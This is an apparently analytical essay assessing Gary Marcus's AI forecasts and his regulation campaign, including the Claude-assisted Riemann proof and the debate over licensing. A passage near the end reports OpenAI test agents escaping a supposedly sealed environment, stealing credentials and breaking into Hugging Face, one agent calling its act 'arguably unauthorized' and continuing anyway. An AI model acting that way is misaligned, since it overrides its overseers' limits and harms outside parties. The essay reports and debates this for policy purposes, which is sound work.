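The essay set no test for "fully understand", but its title made a claim about what people believed, and that belief has since spread. In November 2026 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that many of the smartest people he knows expect AI to start improving itself within 12 to 18 months. They may be wrong, but the fever had not broken. The models also kept improving quickly. Even if new training methods and tools deserve the credit rather than sheer size, the essay would hardly have led readers to expect the progress of the next fourteen months.

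In *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall*, Lovely (2026) traces the "wall" headlines from Marcus's 2022 essay through the reports of late 2024. He accepts that nobody knows whether AI will keep getting better, but argues that nobody knows when it will stop either, and that pretending to know is increasingly dangerous.

Optimists have also been poor at predicting dates. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars that it would not be, and in January 2025 he listed "no AGI this year" among 25 predictions for the year. He was right on any demanding definition of AGI. Marcus's *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) replies to a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee who had said on television that humanity might not be here in five years. He gave 2030 as the date.

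### Predictions about reliability and profit

In December 2022, before GPT-4 came out, Marcus predicted that it would still make things up, reason unreliably, and behave unpredictably when programmers connected it to a database or a virtual assistant. The first two predictions were right. The third was reasonable for GPT-4 itself, which often failed when OpenAI connected it to other software the following spring. But it was a poor guide to where the technology was going, because models that operate other programs are now ordinary products.

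That same month he wrote in *Wired* that 2023 might well see the first death by chatbot. In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot, and that his widow blamed the chatbot. Its role in his death is open to dispute, but Marcus had foreseen this kind of harm. Several families have since sued AI companies over similar cases.

Marcus made his most successful list of predictions in March 2024. For the rest of that year, he expected seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4, no GPT-5 or a disappointing one, price wars, no lasting technical advantage for any company, no robust solution to hallucinations, and modest profits. Nearly all of this came true. The main development he missed was OpenAI's o1, a new kind of model that worked through problems step by step before answering. It was released that September and led to much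 of the progress since.

The list for 2025 was more cautious and also mostly right. He expected companies to hype *agents*, systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves, but thought the agents would remain far from reliable outside narrow uses. He thought AI would replace fewer than 10 percent of workers. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (2026), Marcus still describes the effects on employment as more modest than some people expected. In the 2025 list, he also suggested with low confidence that generative AI might play an important part in a large cyberattack. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude, its language model, to attack about thirty organizations.

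Many of these forecasts were easy, however. "Hallucinations will continue" is right if models produce any at all, and it doesn't specify how fast they are becoming rarer. Marcus mostly predicts what AI won't do in the coming year, and someone who assumed that each year would resemble the last would have scored nearly as well. He deserves the most credit for the forecasts that prominent people rejected at the time, such as that there would be no AGI by the end of 2025 and no GPT-5 in 2024.

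Marcus's forecasts have been least accurate on financial timing. In August 2024 he wrote that the generative AI bubble would collapse within days or weeks, and regretted having just predicted in *Wired* that it would last until 2025. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion that October and at $500 billion a year later. In his predictions for 2025, he said that the valuations of major AI companies could well begin to fall that year, but they rose.

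The stock market fell so sharply in November 2026 that President Trump intervened to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to *AI #196*, an issue of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly roundup (Mowshowitz, 2026). It is too early to say whether this was the collapse Marcus had in mind. His underlying argument, that AI companies do not earn enough to justify their spending, could still prove right. It does not depend on his view of the technology, since railways and the early internet changed the world even though they ruined investors.

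### Casey Newton's criticism

In December 2024, the technology journalist Casey Newton attacked Marcus in *Platformer*, Newton's newsletter. Newton divided AI's critics into two camps, those who think AI is real and dangerous and those who think "AI is fake and it sucks". He put himself in the first and blamed Marcus for inspiring the second. According to Riley's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (2024), Newton thought the second camp was too fixated on present flaws to see how fast the technology was advancing.

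Riley, a skeptic himself, replied that hardly any of the people concerned believe AI is fake. Cognitive scientists such as Melanie Mitchell doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, but many of them think other methods could achieve it. Marcus answered in his newsletter that Newton's portrait of him was distorted. His earlier statements support his objection. He thinks AI is dangerous partly because it doesn't work well enough, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, mainly because he feared the very wide use of unreliable AI.

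Newton was therefore wrong about what Marcus believes, but he had a better case about Marcus's effect on readers. Someone who regularly read his posts about chatbots' mistakes could easily conclude that the technology wasn't making progress. That conclusion looked easier to defend in December 2024 than it does now.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The problem dates from 1859 and was the most famous in mathematics. Aaronson explains it for general readers as the claim that the number of primes up to *n* is very close to what one would expect if each whole number *x* had an independent 1/ln(*x*) chance of being prime, with an error never much larger than √*n*. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*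 that a week before the release, forecasters had put the solution at 2035.

The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no human-readable version. Several people compiled the code independently. The next day, the groups that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of established mathematics, announced that the proof was correct. As Torres describes the checks, two separate tools confirmed that the theorem in the code was the Riemann hypothesis as already stated in Mathlib. Lean's *kernel*, the core program that checks each step, accepted the proof, and so did several independently written checkers, which guards against a bug in the kernel.

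Marcus responded on November 22 in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026). He called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people were misreading it. He wrote that Claude could not have done it alone, because Alpöge had guided the work for months. The proof had also depended on Lean and on a library of over two million lines that people had spent years building, and nothing comparable exists for biology, business or robotics. He found the 250,000-page proof inelegant and wrote that, as far as he had heard, it introduced no new techniques or concepts. He compared it to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, an amazing feat of brute force that "didn't generalize to all that much else".

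Some of this no longer held by the end of the week. On November 24 Alpöge explained that the 250,000 pages had been a joke and that he had expected mathematicians to recognize it, according to *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026), a report in Taiwan's *Liberty Times* (自由時報). Marcus was one of many who had believed it. By November 26, Mowshowitz reported, Anthropic had used Claude to cut the code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Marcus's remark about new techniques was a worse mistake, because the announcement he linked to describes some. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge calls one of his two starting ideas "new and shocking" and gives an example of a step suggested by Claude that he thought would astonish other mathematicians.

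Marcus was right that Alpöge's guidance mattered. Alpöge wrote that he had led the work to the right setting, but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". This one case doesn't show that AI generally needs this much help, however. Most of the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to a *Quanta* article that Torres summarizes. On November 23, three computer scientists published a faster method for a classic problem about networks and credited its main ideas entirely to AI, as Aaronson reported in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

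Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, drew a conclusion nearly opposite to the one the Deep Blue comparison suggests. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that the methods behind the proof should extend to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI.

Marcus and Yudkowsky both think the methods work best where a computer can tell right answers from wrong ones, and Marcus says he predicted as much in 2024. They disagree about how much of the world is like that. A computer can't check a contract negotiation, one of the examples Marcus quotes, and a new drug takes years to test. But a computer can run a program to see whether it works, and researchers can measure whether a change in training produces a better model. If AI gets very good at just programming and improving training, the consequences will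 extend beyond mathematics, a possibility Marcus's post does not discuss. Deep Blue is also a poor comparison because it could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model. Marcus's argument is stronger on Lean and Mathlib, which are specific to mathematics.

Marcus at first accepted the proof but questioned its importance. He later sided with Jennifer Nielsen, who said it was false, and helped spread her claims, as Singal (2026) recounts in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann*. Nielsen, who described herself as a graduate student in physics, had claimed to find a potentially fatal flaw on the day of the announcement. She persisted after the Lean and Mathlib groups had confirmed the result, and on November 23 she wrote that the code "does not prove Riemann". Marcus also demanded apologies from AI researchers and attributed the doubts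 about her to sexism.

The supposed errors were trivially true statements in the code. They are harmless because Lean accepts a theorem only if every step leading to it is valid, and an extra true statement can't make an invalid step pass. On November 24 Aaronson complained, without naming Marcus, of people who seize on things like unused Lean code to declare AI proofs fallacious. The next day he named Marcus and wrote that he had boosted a "crackpot claim". The journalist Jesse Singal faulted Marcus for not making basic checks on Nielsen's claims and credentials.

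The criticism is fair. Marcus is not a number theorist and could not have judged the proof himself, but he didn't need to, because the people best placed to check it had already done so and published how they did it. It was also an odd dispute for him to join, since Lean is the kind of symbolic program he had long wanted AI companies to use. If he has since withdrawn his support for Nielsen's claim, that has attracted much less notice than his endorsement.

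## Campaigning for AI regulation

In March 2023, Marcus signed an open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, organized the letter, and more than 1,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk. Some people were surprised that a skeptic had signed.

Marcus replied in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that his beliefs had not changed and that he still thought language models had little to do with AGI. His immediate worry was "Mediocre AI", which is unreliable but has huge numbers of users and growing access to other software. He argued that the damage a system can do depends less on its intelligence than on its power, which often depends on what it can access, and gave the example that a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. To show that AI's access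 was growing, he cited Adept, a startup that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any program.

The pause proposed in the letter was an odd remedy for this problem, because it would have delayed GPT-4's successors but left GPT-4 on the market. It made more sense as a response to Marcus's longer-term worry that today's models are a "dress rehearsal" for systems that will be harder to control. No leading laboratory paused. The idea returned in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of such laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

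### The agency proposal and the Senate hearing

In April 2023 Marcus and Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford, published *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence* in *The Economist*. The Decoder quotes their call for a "global, neutral, non-profit" body, which they wanted governments and large technology companies to support. Its work would include developing tools against misinformation and considering how to penalize people who spread it widely. They cited the international agencies for atomic energy and civil aviation as precedents.

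The libertarian Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* directly rebuts Marcus's proposal. It warns that governments could use the agency's verdicts on misinformation as a pretext for punishing speech. This is a serious objection, and calling the agency "neutral" does not answer it. The rebuttal also questions whether inspection could work, because generative AI has countless users and purposes. The users are too many to inspect, but only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, and inspectors could visit those companies. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted several overlapping institutions instead of one agency, and so far the prediction has held.

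On May 16, 2023, Marcus testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI and Christina Montgomery of IBM. The transcript is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Marcus compared current AI systems to "bulls in a china shop" and described a chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a nonexistent newspaper article. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for two or three specific reforms. Marcus asked for a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration conducts for new medicines. He also asked for an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them, and for money for research on more trustworthy AI. Altman asked for an agency to license systems above a certain level of capability, tests for dangerous abilities such as self-replication, and independent audits.

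The two plans would have covered different systems, although both men agreed when Senator Lindsey Graham proposed a licensing agency. Marcus's review depended mainly on how many people would use a product, whereas Altman's license depended on what the system could do. A mediocre chatbot with 100 million users might therefore have needed only Marcus's review, while a very capable model that a laboratory kept to itself would have needed only Altman's license.

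Marcus (2023) gave more detail in *Replies to Senate Queries*, his written answers to the senators. A company planning a large release would have to make a case that its system was safe, and outside experts could demand more data. Small research deployments would need little more than registration. On copyright, he wanted companies to get permission before training on protected work. After perhaps three years, systems that could not identify and pay their sources would lose legal access to such work.

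The day after the hearing, Marcus said he had seen "a lot of seriousness" among the senators, according to ITPro Today. Congress has since enacted none of his main proposals, but states have done more. *The U.S. has 1,200 AI bills and no good test* (Sonnenfeld, Marcus and Henriques, 2026) describes a California transparency law for the largest developers and a New York law that requires them to report incidents within 72 hours. The federal government has mostly resisted his ideas on copyright and international rules. In 2026 it secured a G20 agreement on light regulation and backed OpenAI in a major copyright case, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026).

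| What Marcus asked for in 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside review before wide release | No federal law. Five companies have agreed to voluntary government testing |
| A national AI agency with power to recall products | Not created. New York has provided for a state oversight office |
| An international AI agency | Not created |
| Audits after release | Voluntary. Six companies promised in September 2026 to use outside auditors |
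| Licenses and watermarks, so that victims can trace harm to its source | No federal requirement |
| Disclosure of training data | Partly required in the EU and California, but not by federal law |
| Permission before training on copyrighted work | Not adopted |
| Public research on more trustworthy AI | Some funding, but nothing like the international laboratory he suggested |

Review before release has gained the most support. By July 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all wanted outside testing of their most advanced models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In May the White House planned to sign an order setting up voluntary reviews, but called off the signing about three hours beforehand (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). It later issued an order.

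### Taming Silicon Valley

Marcus set out his case for general readers in *Taming Silicon Valley*, published in September 2024. He argued that AI companies keep the profits and leave the public to deal with the harms, such as kidnapping scams that use cloned voices, "without them paying a nickel" (quoted in Hendrix, 2024). He called for payment for data, privacy, transparency, legal liability, independent oversight and a national agency, largely extending the demands he had made to the Senate. By then he trusted politicians less, so he also urged citizens to organize and to consider boycotts.

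The argument for liability does not depend on how well AI works. A factory that pollutes a river harms other people whether or not its products work, and making it pay for the damage gives it a reason to stop. Liability also means that regulators do not have to predict every harm. But it works only if victims can show who caused the harm, which is hard with an anonymous scam or a false story that thousands of accounts repeat. The public also gets benefits from AI that it does not pay for, including a great deal of free help from chatbots.

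Political misinformation, a leading example of such harms in the book, has so far been less damaging than Marcus feared. He and Reuel had described an "imminent threat" to the 2024 presidential election. AI fakes circulated that year, but there is little evidence that they changed the result. Fraud with cloned voices is a better example, because individual victims can show what they lost.

### His view of extinction risk

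In the March 2023 essay, Marcus wrote of the chance of catastrophe, "We have no earthly idea." He had mentioned 1 percent on Twitter, but only as a thought experiment, and added that "it's not 0%". Two months later, Altman signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but Marcus did not. "I'm not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now," he told Jammot (2023), in *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*. He said the scenarios were not concrete enough. He took nuclear war more seriously. For example, someone might use AI to manipulate the markets, and Americans might wrongly blame Russia and retaliate.

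In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that the industry understood the risks and was going ahead anyway, as PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) summarizes. In a post that Talking Points Memo quotes, Marcus answered that Coxon was exaggerating what AI was likely to do soon, but called his description of dangerous thinking inside the laboratories "disconcerting (and plausible)". Marcus's own view of extinction risk seems to have changed little, though he now objects more to the timing of the scenarios than to their vagueness.

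### The White House accord and the harms of 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text acknowledged that legislation might make sense later, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. That evening Marcus told PBS News that self-regulation was not enough. A week later he warned on Fox Business that AI would cause deaths and that the White House's approach left infrastructure exposed, as Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

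Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, made a similar criticism in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), objecting that companies remain free to decide how much oversight they get. The accord did secure a promise of outside audits, which Congress had not done in three years. But each company hires its own auditor and designs the controls that the auditor checks, which falls far short of oversight by an agency like the FDA.

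On October 24 Marcus listed what he saw as the harms of generative AI. They included fake pornography made without the subject's consent, phishing, disinformation, government surveillance, the use of artists' work without payment, and "cognitive surrender", people's habit of letting AI think for them. He also cited a wave of hacks that some were calling "Black October". He concluded that it was "not hard" to argue that the technology had done more harm than good.

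The list is a good summary of what people should worry about, but it can't support the conclusion that AI is a net detriment. Marcus gave no estimate of the size of any of these harms. On the benefits, he cited an economist who thought that many had failed to appear, and friends who found AI useful for programming. In 2023 he had dismissed a request to rank AI against other dangers, replying that car accidents kill fewer people than cancer and we still have seat belt laws. That is a good reason to regulate a harm without measuring it against others, but judging whether AI is a net detriment requires comparing its total harms with its total benefits.

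### Overrated and dangerous

Marcus calls for strict rules on AI even though he considers it overrated. He reconciles the two positions with an argument about power and access, which is sound as far as it goes. A medical chatbot can hurt people because it works badly, and the harm grows with the number of patients who trust it. An overrated system can also be capable enough to cause harm, since one that falls well short of AGI can still write a convincing phishing email.

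Phishing emails, cloned voices and fake photographs are dangerous because AI produces them well. Marcus's lists have always combined such harms with those caused by AI's failures, and "Mediocre AI" describes only the failures. Better models should reduce the failures but make the other harms worse.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing hundreds of agents in what should have been a sealed environment when they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In an interview by Brangham and Norris for PBS News, Marcus said that AI systems were clearly becoming more powerful, but he put more emphasis on OpenAI's mistakes, saying the company had not isolated the agents properly or watched them closely enough. He read out a message in which an agent described its own attack as "arguably unauthorized" and said any decent monitoring system should have caught it.

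Marcus was right about the monitoring. His other explanation was that such systems lack comprehension, so nobody can tell them not to steal credentials and expect them to understand. The message he had just read out is evidence against this, because the agent correctly described what it was doing, recognized that this was probably forbidden, and did it anyway. OpenAI could not count on the agent to stay within its instructions, but that is different from the agent misunderstanding them.

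The incidents also required capable models. GPT-4 was less reliable than the 2026 models in almost every way, yet nobody had to worry that several hundred copies of it would break into another company. When a criminal directs the attack, unreliability may even protect the victim, since a hacking tool that often fails does less damage. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House moved toward controlling releases in the spring because new models could find security flaws so quickly. These incidents strengthen Marcus's case for regulation but weaken the reason he first gave for it.

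### Opponents of licensing

Marcus co-wrote one of the best statements of the case against licensing, a May 2026 essay with Sonnenfeld and others. They credit him with proposing FDA-like vetting to the Senate in 2023, but argue that mandatory approval of the most advanced models, as politicians were discussing it, would be a mistake. In their view, most harm arises from how people use a model, so a rule about its release regulates the wrong stage. Users could also switch to freely available models that no regulator controls. No federal agency has the expertise to test the models, and only four or five companies could easily afford to comply, which would protect them from smaller rivals.

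The essay supports a narrower federal review of whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is closer to Altman's proposal at the hearing than to Marcus's review of widely used products. The essay also praises Anthropic's voluntary disclosures about Mythos, a model the company had withheld because of its hacking ability, as a way to protect the public without new legal powers. Marcus sounded much less satisfied with voluntary measures that autumn, possibly because of the break-in at Hugging Face. In *US AI policy is a clumsy mess*, he had presented the essay as a framework for judging bills rather than an endorsement of any.

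However, opponents of a licensing law have not avoided licensing. The White House intervened over the release of Mythos without legal authority or published thresholds, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". By August, critics were complaining that its secret rules put smaller companies at a disadvantage (Nolan, 2026). Licensing does risk favoring large companies, but a public law would at least let smaller ones see the rules and challenge them in court.

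### Critics who fear more capable AI

Other critics think Marcus worries too much about mediocre systems and too little about what comes after them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the same Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he studies how people can keep power, forever, over machines more powerful than themselves (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023). Making products reliable would not solve this problem, because a machine could do everything well and still pursue the wrong goal. Some who share this fear want to slow AI development. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe a new campaign, Team Human, that demands an international agreement to do so.

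The drug approval model arguably has a serious gap, because an AI agent with internet access can harm the public while it is still in the laboratory, unlike a new medicine. Marcus's 2023 plan would hardly have covered the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a test, because he wanted only minimal requirements for small research deployments and closer scrutiny for large releases. After the attack, he called for compulsory standards for isolating and monitoring agents inside laboratories, updated as the technology changes, with criminal liability for companies that ignore them and cause harm.
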